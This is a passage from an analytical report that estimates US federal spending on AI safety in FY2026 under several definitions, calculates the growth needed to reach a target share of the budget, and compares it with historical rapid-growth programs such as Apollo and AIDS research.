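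The Force's advice could affect future budgets more than its own costs do. Its charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have to report security breaches to the government. If they did, an agency would need staff to receive and investigate the reports. But the 120 days end on 12 February 2027, eleven days after the FY2028 request is due, so the Force's recommendations would shape that request only if the administration submits it late again or amends it.

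### Secret and unpublished spending

The NSA has the central role in testing models under the order, and its director decides which ones qualify for special handling. Its AI Security Center also works with CAISI on evaluations. Under a separate presidential memorandum from June, the center must help AI companies protect their technology, which could include attacking their systems to find weaknesses. The NSA's budget is classified, so there is no public figure for its spending on this work.

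A fellow's memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recommends that government-funded research centers test models against the classified benchmark. The memo suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, and says the Defense Department would need to prepare a formal estimate.

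The government's actual effort is probably smaller for now, because agencies had to begin without new money. If 40 people across the agencies do the order's testing and access work, at $454,000 each, it costs about $18 million a year. Ten people would cost $5 million and 100 would cost $45 million. Only the last four months of FY2026 came after the order, so the cost that year is about a third of the annual amount, or $2 million to $15 million. Even with the same number of people, the cost would triple in FY2027, the first full year.

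The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps protect services such as power and water. The order gives CISA several tasks, but Horizon reports that the agency has lost about a third of its staff over the past year and is on its third acting director. The estimate above includes CISA's help with testing models. Most of its other AI work is cyber defense, which the three counts leave out.

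Some spending is hard to find even though it isn't necessarily secret. After the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website, outside experts urged it to share as much with the public as it used to (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### A range for all oversight

The estimates below are for FY2026, in millions of dollars.

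| Oversight work | Count | Low | Central | High | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA on AI medical devices | Broad | 18 | 46 | 91 | 2%, 5% or 10% of device staff |
| NHTSA on automated driving | Broad | 5 | 13 | 26 | 10, 25 or 50 employees |
| Transportation Department's automation safety center | Broad | 1 | 4 | 4 | FY2026 estimate, with FY2025 spending as the minimum |
| FTC on AI cases | Broad | 2 | 8 | 16 | 5, 20 or 40 employees |
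| BIS on AI chip exports | Broad, disputed | 12 | 31 | 61 | 10%, 25% or 50% of enforcement staff |
| Testing and access under the executive order | Narrow | 2 | 6 | 15 | 10, 40 or 100 employees for four months |
| Other work of the NSA's AI Security Center | Narrow or middle | – | – | – | Classified |
| **Total** | | **40** | **108** | **213** | |
| **Total without chip exports** | | **28** | **77** | **152** | |

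Oversight therefore costs between $40 million and $213 million a year, plus the cost of the NSA's other work. The FDA and BIS account for most of the range, so the first step in narrowing it would be to better estimate the share of their spending that goes to AI.

The table leaves out the costs of other agencies that oversee AI as part of their normal work, such as bank regulators and those that enforce laws against discrimination in hiring, which would raise the total. Some of the people who test models under the order may also be counted already in the research estimates, in the figure for TRAINS, CAISI's task force with other agencies. This overlap is small, about $1 million at the central estimates.

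### What established safety regulators cost

Regulators of older dangerous technologies have much larger budgets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, had a budget of about $940 million in FY2024, nearly nine times the central estimate for AI oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration's safety office, which certifies aircraft and inspects airlines, had about $1.7 billion.

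The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets more than four fifths of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration depends more on taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel. The FDA's reliance on fees falls between the two. Akin Gump's *Ambitious Priorities* reports that the FY2027 request would give the FDA $7.2 billion, including $3.9 billion from fees.

Fees can let a regulator grow when Congress has little money to spare. The FDA's device program gained $72 million between FY2025 and FY2026, $64 million of it from higher fees. Fee income rose 16% while appropriations rose 2%. For FY2027, the FDA's device center expects $539 million in fees and $466 million in appropriations (Orr, 2026, *FDA Budget Request Reflects $1B Planned CDRH Spending*).

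Fee funding affects any forecast that measures AI safety spending as a share of federal outlays. Official outlay totals subtract fees like those of the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but not aviation taxes, which count as government revenue. An AI regulator that spent $1 billion a year and collected all of it in such fees would add almost nothing to net outlays. About $23 million of the estimated $46 million for AI medical devices comes from fees, so subtracting them lowers the central estimate for all oversight from $108 million to about $85 million. A forecast question should specify whether it counts spending before or after fees are subtracted.

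To collect fees, a regulator also needs something to charge for. Device makers pay the FDA to review their products, and reactor owners pay for licenses and inspections. Executive Order 14409 does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of AI models, so Congress would probably have to create such a requirement before fees could pay for much oversight of AI companies.

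## The total, its share of the budget and the growth needed to raise it

In FY2026 the federal government spent roughly $291 million on AI safety under the broad count, or about 0.004% of total outlays. The middle count includes $189 million of that, and the narrow count $32 million. Each total is the sum of CAISI's budget and the central estimates for research and oversight.

The narrow count includes half of AI Forge and a fifth of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and the middle count includes all of both. For CAISI, the low and central figures are its $10 million appropriation, and the high figure adds half of its loan.

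| FY2026, millions of dollars | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| NNSA's red-teaming of AI models | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Testing and access under the executive order | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Other agencies' work for TRAINS | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Narrow parts of AI Forge and NSF's safety program | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| **Narrow count** | **13** | **32** | **82** |
| *Share of total outlays* | 0.00018% | 0.00043% | 0.0011% |
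| NIST's AI research outside CAISI | 15 | 28 | 40 |
| Other NSF research, including TRAILS | 10 | 41 | 101 |
| Other Pentagon research, including SABER | 10 | 43 | 108 |
| Reliability tests of military AI | 0 | 29 | 87 |
| Homeland Security, NIH and other agencies | 0 | 16 | 62 |
| **Middle count** | **48** | **189** | **480** |
| *Share of total outlays* | 0.00065% | 0.0026% | 0.0065% |
| FDA, NHTSA, FTC and the automation safety center | 26 | 71 | 137 |
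| BIS enforcement on AI chips | 12 | 31 | 61 |
| **Broad count** | **86** | **291** | **678** |
| *Share of total outlays* | 0.0012% | 0.0039% | 0.0092% |

Even the high total for the broad count is below $740 million, which is 0.01% of outlays. The totals leave out classified work at the NSA, IARPA's research, and the work of regulators such as bank supervisors. This omitted work would have to cost about $450 million a year to raise the central total to 0.01% of outlays. That seems unlikely, since it is more than everything in the table combined, but nobody without access to classified budgets can rule it out.

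For readers who don't regard chip controls as AI oversight, the broad count is $260 million. Excluding the device fees that the FDA collects would lower it by another $23 million.

The middle total equals 4.5% of the $4.19 billion that agencies estimated for AI research in FY2025. That share seems plausible for a field in which most projects aim to make AI more capable or apply it to something else. But it isn't independent evidence for the total, because several of the estimates started as assumed percentages of that same research.

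### Which estimates matter most

The low and high totals for the broad count are $592 million apart, and four estimates account for more than half of the gap. They cover reliability tests of military AI ($87 million between low and high), NSF's general AI research ($84 million), the FDA's work on AI devices ($73 million) and the Pentagon's general AI research ($71 million). In each case, the agency's overall spending is fairly well known, but the share that goes to safety is uncertain.

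Settling whether CAISI's budget is $10 million or $15 million would barely narrow the gap in the broad total, although CAISI gets more public attention than any other program in the table. For the narrow count, the most useful missing figure is NNSA's spending on red-teaming. Its estimated range, from zero to $30 million, accounts for over 40% of the gap.

The extreme totals are also less likely than they look. Spending would be as low as $86 million only if every central estimate were too high, and if the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out. A rough way to allow for this is to square the distance between each central estimate and its high estimate, add the squares, and take the square root of the sum. The result is the distance from the central total to the high end of the range. The same calculation with the low estimates gives the distance to the low end.

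However, the estimates for NSF and the Pentagon use the same assumed safety shares, so if one is too low, the other probably is too. Treating the two as a single estimate gives a range of about $220 million to $430 million for the broad count. That range is better for most forecasts, but it is not a statistical confidence interval, because the inputs are still judgments.

### How the totals compare with published guesses

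Few people have published a figure for all federal spending on AI safety. One estimate appeared in a statement drafted in 2024 for AI experts to sign, as part of a question about why the US spent $800 billion a year on its military but less than $0.1 billion on AI safety. By those figures, military spending was more than 8,000 times as large.

The $0.1 billion figure was based on the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget and an estimate that the whole world spent between $0.1 billion and $0.2 billion a year, rather than on a sum of agency budgets. The worldwide estimate mainly covered private foundations' grants and AI companies' safety teams, and it counted only research on risks from advanced AI. It included NSF's safety program at $10 million a year, far more than the program cost the government each year.

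"Less than $0.1 billion" still holds for the narrow count, whose high estimate for FY2026 is $82 million. Open Philanthropy alone made about $46 million of AI safety grants in 2023, more than the narrow count's central estimate of government spending in FY2026. But the figure is too low for the other two counts, whose central estimates are nearly $0.2 billion for the middle count and nearly $0.3 billion for the broad count.

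The military comparison is also out of date. Infostart's *2 000 000 000 000 dollár* (2026), a Hungarian report on US Treasury figures, puts FY2026 defense spending at $917 billion. That is about 29,000 times the narrow count, 4,900 times the middle count and 3,200 times the broad count. CBO (2026) gives $903 billion for the year's discretionary defense appropriations, which would barely change the ratios.

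So a ratio of 8,000 is too low for the narrow count and probably too high for the others. The two sides of the comparison also overlap, because more than a third of the middle count is Pentagon spending. Aircraft carriers cost more than researchers however serious the two threats are, so a large ratio alone does not show that AI safety needs more money. That depends on how much danger each extra dollar would remove.

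Other published comparisons cover a single office and leave out what the rest of the US government spends. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) found that the US had announced less for its safety institute than the UK, the EU, Canada or Singapore. The sums covered different numbers of years, and the group, which wanted more funding, described the US as "middling at best" on a yearly basis.

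The total is just as easy to overstate. *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, includes the $223 million requested for all of BIS. Counting the bureau's entire FY2026 budget of $235 million, instead of the $31 million estimated for AI chips, would raise the broad total by 70%.

### Calculating the required growth rate

The required growth rate is the constant yearly increase that would take spending from its present level to a chosen share of the budget by a chosen year. It depends on five numbers:

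| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Present yearly spending on AI safety |
| B | The present federal budget, measured as total outlays |
| b | The budget's own yearly growth |
| s | The target share of the budget |
| n | The number of years until the target date |

If spending grows at a rate g, it will be S × (1 + g)^n after n years. By then the budget will be B × (1 + b)^n, and the target will be the share s of that. Spending meets the target when the two amounts are equal:

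S × (1 + g)^n = s × B × (1 + b)^n

Dividing both sides by S and taking the nth root gives the required rate:

g = (1 + b) × (s × B ÷ S)^(1/n) − 1

To meet the target today, spending would have to be s × B ÷ S times its current level. Taking the nth root spreads that increase evenly over n years, and multiplying by 1 + b adds the growth needed to keep up with the budget.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the government spends $100 million on AI safety out of a $7 trillion budget, and the target is 0.1% of the budget. That target is $7 billion, or 70 times present spending. If the budget did not grow, spending would have to multiply by about 8.4 every year to reach the target in two years (8.4 × 8.4 is roughly 70), by 2.9 a year to reach it in four, or by 1.5 a year to reach it in ten.

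The actual budget is larger and growing. Outlays were $7.40 trillion in FY2026, and CBO's projections imply growth of 4.4% a year. With the same $100 million and a deadline four years away, the calculation becomes:

0.1% × $7.40 trillion = $7.4 billion, which is 74 times $100 million

Fourth root of 74 ≈ 2.93

2.93 × 1.044 ≈ 3.06

Spending would have to roughly triple every year, a growth rate of 206%. Multiplying by 3.06 each year would take it from $100 million to $306 million, $938 million, $2.9 billion and then $8.8 billion in FY2030, when the budget would be $8.8 trillion. Based on the same figures, spending would have to multiply by 9.0 a year over two years or by 1.6 a year over ten.

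Budget growth has little effect on a short forecast, since it raises the dollar target by 9% over two years, compared with 54% over ten. Year-to-year variation in outlay growth matters even less, though it slightly affects forecasts for FY2028. When a fiscal year starts on a weekend, some payments due that day move into the year before (CBO 2026). FY2029 starts on a Sunday, so some of its payments will fall in FY2028. CBO projects that outlays other than interest will grow 4.1% in FY2028 and then only 1.2% in FY2029. Smoothing out the difference would lower a 0.1% target for FY2028 by about $100 million, or a little over 1%.

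### How the definition and the deadline change the answer

The next table applies the formula to the central estimates for FY2026. A rate of 100% means that spending doubles every year.

| Target share of total outlays | Count | By FY2028 | By FY2030 | By FY2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Narrow | 402% | 129% | 43% |
| | Middle | 107% | 47% | 20% |
| | Broad | 66% | 32% | 15% |
| 0.1% | Narrow | 1,490% | 307% | 80% |
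| | Middle | 553% | 161% | 51% |
| | Broad | 426% | 134% | 44% |
| 1% | Narrow | 4,920% | 624% | 127% |
| | Middle | 1,970% | 364% | 90% |
| | Broad | 1,560% | 317% | 82% |

Raising AI safety spending to 0.1% of the federal budget would require growth of between 44% and 1,490% a year, depending on what counts as safety spending and when the deadline is. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about what Congress will do and still give very different probabilities that AI safety will get 0.1% of the budget.

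The required annual growth rate usually depends more on the deadline than on the definition of spending. Under the broad count, moving the deadline for reaching 0.1% of the budget from FY2028 to FY2036 cuts the rate from 426% to 44%. With an FY2030 deadline, switching from the narrow to the broad count cuts it from 307% to 134%. The definition matters most when the deadline is close, because the extra growth must happen in fewer years.

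Switching totals partway through a forecast can distort the result just as much. The broad total is nine times the narrow one, so switching from the narrow total to the broad one would look like growth of 74% a year over four years. Switching from the middle total to the broad one would look like growth of 11% a year.

Uncertainty about present spending has a smaller but not trivial effect on the growth needed. Under the broad count, spending would have to grow 218% a year from the low estimate, or 90% a year from the high one, to reach 0.1% by FY2030. Even from the high estimate, it would have to nearly double every year, so better estimates would not make the target look easy.

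The rates in the table also assume that growth starts in FY2027. If a stopgap holds FY2027 spending at the FY2026 level, the broad count would then have to grow 211% a year to reach 0.1% by FY2030, instead of 134%. To reach 0.1% by FY2028, it would have to grow almost 28-fold in a single year.

A target can be far easier to reach when "the budget" is defined more narrowly. The broad count would have to grow 62% a year to reach 0.1% of discretionary outlays by FY2030, given that CBO expects those outlays to grow 1.8% a year. The middle count is already about 0.09% of the roughly $200 billion that the government spends on R&D, so AI safety may already receive a thousandth of federal research money.

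### Where existing proposals would put spending

The largest specific proposals for AI safety funding are for CAISI. The table shows the effect of each, assuming CAISI received the proposed amount and the rest of the broad count stayed at its FY2026 level. The last column shows how much CAISI's funding would have to grow from its $10 million appropriation. That calculation leaves out budget growth because the proposals are fixed dollar amounts.

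| Yearly budget for CAISI | Share of FY2026 outlays | Broad total | CAISI's yearly growth to reach it by FY2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27 million (FY2027 request) | 0.0004% | $308 million | 28% |
| $84 million (IFP's fully equipped center) | 0.0011% | $365 million | 70% |
| $100 million (Obernolte's figure) | 0.0014% | $381 million | 78% |
| $306 million (UK's share, recalculated) | 0.0041% | $587 million | 135% |
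| $850 million (UK's share, according to IFP) | 0.0115% | $1,131 million | 204% |

The $84 million and $100 million proposals would greatly expand CAISI but leave the broad total at about 0.005% of federal outlays. Raising the total to 0.1% would take far more, since 0.1% of outlays would pay for 88 centers of the size IFP recommends. No proposed version of CAISI comes close to that, so reaching 0.1% would require a different kind of spending, such as a large research program or a regulator with thousands of employees.

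Supporters of a larger center prefer to compare it with military spending. IFP points out that $84 million is less than the Pentagon's budget for one hour. The broad count equals a little under three hours of defense spending.

#### Recalculating the British comparison

IFP shows no working for its $850 million figure, and British budget documents point to a much smaller one.

DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, expects public spending of £1,449 billion in 2026/27. The comparison uses shares, so it does not need an exchange rate:

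£60 million ÷ £1,449 billion ≈ 0.00414%

0.00414% × $7.40 trillion ≈ $306 million

Using the previous year's £66 million would raise the answer to about $337 million, 40% of IFP's figure. The calculation would give $850 million only if the UK spent about £166 million a year on the institute or had a total budget of between £520 billion and £575 billion. IFP may have divided by a narrower measure of British spending, such as departments' budgets without pensions and debt interest, while using the whole federal budget for the US. That would exaggerate the share of its budget that the UK spends on the institute.

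The $306 million figure is arguably too low, because the British total includes local government, while American states and cities have budgets separate from the federal one. As a share of national income, public spending is 45.6% in the UK and federal outlays are 23.3% in the US. Matching the institute's share of national income instead would take about $600 million a year.

The UK has also promised the institute more money since IFP published its estimate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October without giving the number of years it covers. Spread over four years, it would raise the institute's budget to £90 million a year and the matching American figure to about $460 million. If the UK spent it all in one year, the American figure would be $919 million for that year. The same package includes £165 million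 for biosecurity, which would not belong in any of the three counts because it is for detecting and countering biological threats, partly with AI.

On DSIT's original plan, the UK's single institute receives 0.0041% of public spending, slightly more than the central estimate of 0.0039% for everything in the American broad count. A like-for-like comparison would also include British regulators, university grants and military testing, which would put the UK further ahead.

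## How often federal programs have grown that fast

To reach 0.1% of federal outlays by FY2030, AI safety spending under the broad count would have to grow 134% a year for four years. Most federal programs grow a few percent in a normal year. A few have grown about as fast as the target requires, nearly all after an attack, an epidemic or a rival's success.

### The ordinary year

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966), in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, compared what agencies requested with what Congress gave them from 1947 through 1963, for more than half of the government's non-defense agencies. Simple rules that stayed the same for years at a time described the results well. In the most basic version, an agency asks for a fixed multiple of last year's appropriation, and Congress grants a fixed fraction of the request. If the agency always asks for 10% more and Congress always grants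 95% of the request, the budget grows 4.5% a year:

1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045

Political scientists call this incremental budgeting. Nobody has to reconsider what the program is worth, and its budget doubles in about 16 years. AI safety spending that grew this way would stay at about 0.004% of federal outlays, because CBO expects total outlays to grow almost as fast.

Incremental budgeting doesn't explain the occasional huge change. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) examined yearly budget changes in several Western democracies, including the US. Compared with a bell curve, there were more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and many more very large increases and cuts.

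The paper concludes that the changes follow a power law, under which bigger changes become rarer only gradually. If the exponent were 2, increases of at least 100% would happen a quarter as often as increases of at least 50%. Under a bell curve in which 50% increases were already rare, 100% increases would almost never happen. The paper attributes the pattern to the way people and organizations process information. Officials can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave most budgets alone until a problem becomes hard to ignore, and then make large changes.

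Calculating the odds of a 134% increase from such a curve would be risky. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020) warns that the usual evidence for a power law, a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, can mislead. A curve of one-year changes also can't show how often a program has several huge increases in a row, which the 0.1% target requires.

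Lasting changes in growth rate seem to be rarer still. *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014) found that the US national budget grew at a fairly steady percentage rate for long periods between 1791 and 2010, and moved to a new path only at critical moments. The study covered the whole budget, so it doesn't show how often single programs make such shifts.

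### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began in 1942 with almost no money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts its cost at $2.2 billion over five years, about 15 times an early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Secrecy helped the project grow. From February 1944, the War Department had what amounted to a "blank check" from congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about it.

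CRS puts the Manhattan Project's peak share of federal outlays at 1%, in 1946. But Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944 as the year of highest spending. Total outlays fell steeply after the war, so the same number of dollars would have been a smaller share of the budget in 1944.

The Apollo program started from a much higher level of funding than AI safety. NASA already had about 1% of the federal budget in FY1961, when President Kennedy proposed landing Americans on the Moon. According to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, NASA's budget authority rose from $964 million that year to $5.25 billion in FY1965, an average of 53% a year. It doubled in only one of those years, FY1963. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* show NASA's share of federal outlays peaking at 4.4% in 1966 and falling to 1.0% by 1975.

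Apollo took 2.2% of federal outlays at its peak, according to CRS, but that figure is probably too low. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) found that the yearly data CRS used leave out ground facilities, civil servants' salaries and other overhead. Dreier puts the program's total cost at $25.8 billion instead of $19.4 billion. Raising the peak share in the same proportion gives about 2.9%.

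NASA could spend so much because it hired other organizations to do most of the work. Its own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, while the number of contractor employees on the program grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

### AIDS research

AIDS research is a closer match for AI safety because it started with very little money inside existing agencies. The Institute of Medicine's *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991) puts NIH's AIDS spending at $3.4 million in FY1982 and $740.5 million in FY1990. Spending grew by an average of 96% a year over those eight years.

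The $3.4 million was about 0.00045% of that year's federal outlays, almost exactly the same share as the narrow count of AI safety spending today. NIH's spending on AIDS research passed 0.01% of outlays after four years and was 0.06% after eight. It did not reach 0.1% until about FY1999, based on that year's budget request as reported in *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs* (Johnson 1998).

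Johnson also gives the Department of Health and Human Services' total discretionary spending on AIDS. This total is a better comparison for the broad count because it includes prevention and treatment programs as well as research.

| Fiscal year | Health department's AIDS spending | Growth over the year before | Share of total outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $29 million | 417% | 0.004% |
| 1984 | $61 million | 114% | 0.007% |
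| 1985 | $109 million | 77% | 0.011% |
| 1986 | $234 million | 115% | 0.024% |
| 1987 | $502 million | 115% | 0.050% |
| 1988 | $962 million | 94% | 0.090% |
| 1989 | $1,304 million | 36% | 0.114% |

In FY1983, this spending was a slightly smaller share of outlays than the broad count is now. It grew 89% a year and passed 0.1% of outlays after six years. If AI safety spending followed the same path from FY2026, it would reach about half the target in FY2030 and pass 0.1% in FY2032.

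At first, NIH had to take money for AIDS from other research. Congress provided the first extra money in a supplemental appropriation in July 1983, about $9 million of the $21.7 million that NIH spent on AIDS that year. The fastest sustained growth began in FY1986, when Congress started setting aside money for AIDS in NIH's regular appropriations. NIH's AIDS funding then grew by 81% to 111% a year for three years.

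NIH also had to change how it worked. It normally waits for scientists to propose projects, which the Institute of Medicine found too slow for an epidemic. NIH therefore invited proposals on particular subjects, reviewed them faster and accepted some with weaker scores. It also signed large contracts, which accounted for 53% of the AIDS budget in FY1986. Staff working on AIDS grew from 27 in FY1982 to more than 1,000 in FY1990, but hiring limits and a shortage of laboratory space still held the program back.

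Estimates of federal AIDS spending depend as much on what is counted as estimates of AI safety spending do. In FY1990, NIH spent $741 million on AIDS research. Steckel's *Federal expenditures for HIV research, education, prevention, medical care, and cash assistance* gives $1,142 million for research across the government. Johnson's total, which also includes prevention, medical care and disability payments, is $3.1 billion. Depending on the definition, a forecaster using AIDS as a precedent could estimate a peak share several times too high or too low.

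### After September 11 and during the pandemic

The budget tables count the Coast Guard, customs service and other agencies as "Homeland Security" even for years before the department existed. This avoids the common error of treating the department's budget as if it grew from zero when the department was created. These agencies accounted for 0.5% to 0.7% of federal outlays every year from 1962 to 1996. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, their outlays roughly doubled in two years, from about $15 billion in FY2001 to $32 billion in FY2003. They grew 46% a year over that period and reached about 1.5% of federal outlays.

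One much smaller program, NIH's research on defending against biological attack, grew far faster. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the autumn of 2001, its funding rose from roughly $50 million in FY2001 to more than $1.5 billion in FY2003, partly to build secure laboratories. That is growth of around 450% a year, slightly more than the 426% a year that the broad count would need to reach 0.1% by FY2028. In FY2003 the program made up about 0.07% of outlays.

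Operation Warp Speed, the effort to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, grew even faster. It did not exist at the start of 2020, had about $10 billion when the administration announced it in May, and had about $18 billion by the end of the year. The $18 billion equaled a little under 0.3% of FY2020 outlays. The program did not have to wait for the regular appropriations bills because Congress had already passed emergency laws with very large sums for the pandemic. Much of the money paid companies to make vaccine doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

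| Program | Start | End of rapid growth | Yearly growth | Share of outlays at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Almost nothing, 1942 | 1944 or 1946 | No meaningful rate | About 1% |
| NASA during Apollo | $964 million, FY1961 | $5.25 billion, FY1965 | 53% | Over 4% |
| NIH's AIDS research | $3.4 million, FY1982 | $741 million, FY1990 | 96% | 0.06% |
| Health department's AIDS spending | $29 million, FY1983 | $1.3 billion, FY1989 | 89% | 0.11% |
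| Homeland security agencies | $15 billion, FY2001 | $32 billion, FY2003 | 46% | 1.5% |
| NIH's biodefense research | $50 million, FY2001 | $1.5 billion, FY2003 | 450% | 0.07% |
| Operation Warp Speed | Nothing, early 2020 | $18 billion, end of 2020 | No meaningful rate | 0.3% |

Rapid growth often reverses. The Congressional Research Service found that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo, and energy research after the 1973 oil crisis all rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. Energy research peaked at 0.5% of federal outlays in 1980. Spending on a program could therefore pass a target and fall back below it before the year a forecast covers.

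NIH's budget shows that slower growth can also be hard to sustain. Congress doubled the budget in the five years to FY2003, a growth rate of 15% a year. Its purchasing power then fell fairly steadily for more than a decade (Sekar 2020, *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*). The broad count of AI safety spending would also have to grow 15% a year to reach 0.01% of outlays by FY2036, but for twice as long as NIH's budget did.

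### What safety research received without a disaster

All of these programs responded to something that had already happened. Safety research on a new technology usually has to compete for money before anyone has been badly hurt. Two earlier technologies show how much funding such research has received.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a meter. Some scientists worried that such tiny particles could harm people's lungs or the environment. Funding for research mainly about those risks grew from about $38 million in FY2006, a little under 3% of the initiative's funding, to about $90 million in FY2010, or 5%. That is growth of about 24% a year, with no disaster to drive it. The broad count needs to grow faster, at 32% a year, to reach 0.01% of outlays by FY2030.

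The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, set aside money from the start to study the ethical, legal and social effects of genetic knowledge, such as discrimination by employers and insurers. The share began at about 3%, and in 1993 Congress required NIH to spend at least 5% of its genome research budget this way. A fixed percentage protects a small field's funding and raises it as the larger program grows, but no faster than the program unless the law changes or officials decide to exceed the minimum. Ethics research also differs somewhat from safety research, since much of the project's ethics work concerned how people should use a technology that worked as intended.

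Both fields ended up with about 5% of the research money for their technology. The middle count puts AI safety at a similar share, 4.5% of federal AI research money, though that figure rests partly on assumed percentages. AI safety may therefore already receive roughly the share we would expect from these precedents.

Even if the government spent its entire current AI research budget on safety, AI safety would still receive less than 0.1% of federal outlays. If safety received 5% of AI research funding, reaching 0.1% would require an AI research budget of $148 billion, about three quarters of what the government now spends on all R&D. Federal R&D spending grew only about as fast as the economy between 1953 and 2004, according to the Congressional Budget Office, so an increase on that scale would need an exceptional cause.

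### What the fast cases had in common

CRS gives three reasons, besides money, why energy research turned out differently from the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The two earlier programs responded to a threat from a foreign rival, each had one clear goal, and the government was the customer for what they produced. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as cheap fuel and a clean environment, and its results had to appeal to private companies.

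The case for AI safety spending rests at least partly on a threat, since officials worry about Chinese AI and about models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. But rivalry with China is also an argument for spending the money on more capable AI. During the space race, the US responded to Soviet rockets by building better rockets. A member of Congress is less likely to see research on controlling AI as the answer to a powerful Chinese model, though a government would find its own AI systems harder to use if it couldn't trust them.

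In its goals, AI safety looks more like energy research. One goal, testing every leading model for dangerous abilities before release, is about as concrete as landing on the Moon, and an agency could estimate its cost and report on its progress. But even the fully equipped testing center that IFP proposes would cost only about 1% of the 0.1% target. Research on keeping advanced AI under human control could use much more money, but researchers do not agree on what the finished product would be. Private companies would also have to use most of the results.

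An agency also has to be able to spend the money. NASA had 10,000 employees before Apollo, and NIH had a budget of more than $3.5 billion and a nationwide grant system before the AIDS epidemic. CAISI has a few dozen employees at most. NSF, DARPA and the Energy Department's laboratories could handle much larger sums. Computing for safety research could also cost a great deal without requiring many new civil servants.

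NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has also managed a sudden funding increase before. The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act gave the Commerce Department about $50 billion over five years for semiconductor factories and research, and NIST ran the program. That averaged about $10 billion a year, more than 0.1% of federal outlays, for a program that had barely existed. The United States had a foreign rival, a defined product to make, and companies ready to build factories. AI safety has no comparable list of expensive things to build, unless Congress decides to pay for large government computing centers.

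### Two ways to misread these cases

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous partly because the government spent so much on them. Looking only at famous cases makes rapid growth seem normal, because it leaves out the many lesser-known programs that asked for far more money and got only slightly more.

Federal spending on AIDS research grew rapidly, but a serious danger does not guarantee such growth. The Institute of Medicine noted that the government spent more on AIDS research than on stroke and chronic lung disease, even though those diseases killed more people. There were reasons to treat AIDS differently, since it was infectious, spreading and killing mainly young adults.

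Counting every agency, whether or not it grew, avoids much of this problem. The budget tables give each agency's share of outlays, so it is possible to check how often a share rose at least 2.5-fold in four years, which is about what the broad count needs to reach 0.01%. Dividing 1962 to 1994 into eight four-year periods, and leaving out catch-all rows and two offices whose shares mostly round to zero, gives 214 cases. The share rose that much in five of them, or about 2%:

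- NASA, from 1962 to 1966
- The Environmental Protection Agency, from 1970 to 1974
- The Small Business Administration, from 1970 to 1974
- The part of Social Security that pays poor elderly and disabled people, from 1970 to 1974
- The Commerce Department, from 1974 to 1978

Some of these figures are uncertain because the tables are rounded, especially those for the Small Business Administration. No agency's share rose much more than fivefold, while the broad count would have to rise about 25-fold to reach 0.1%.

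The Environmental Protection Agency is the closest of the five to an AI regulator. Its share of federal spending rose from 0.2% to 0.8% in the four years after President Nixon created it. Most of the added money helped cities build sewage treatment plants, and writing and enforcing rules cost much less. A new AI regulator might likewise cost little unless Congress also had it fund something expensive.

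The 2% figure is probably too low for AI safety, because a small program's budget can multiply more easily than a whole agency's. The health department's AIDS spending grew 417% in FY1983, which took only $23 million more, while growth of 36% in FY1989 took $342 million. Doubling CAISI's budget would cost $10 million, which an appropriations committee could find without attracting much attention.

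That advantage disappears as a program grows. On a steady path to 0.1% of outlays by FY2030, spending under the broad count would have to rise by about $5 billion in the last year, more than half of NSF's budget. High growth rates in a program's first years are therefore a poor guide to how fast it can grow later. Programs that started with a similar share of the budget, such as the health department's AIDS spending, are a safer comparison.

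### A base rate for AI safety

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. There is no list of every small federal program that people hoped would grow quickly, so any count of comparable cases is an estimate.

One way to estimate this is to count prominent national concerns. Suppose that in each of the 21 four-year periods since FY1943, five to ten dangers or technologies were prominent enough that Congress might have launched a very large program. In the 1970s, for example, the list would include cancer, pollution and energy. That gives 105 to 210 chances for rapid growth.

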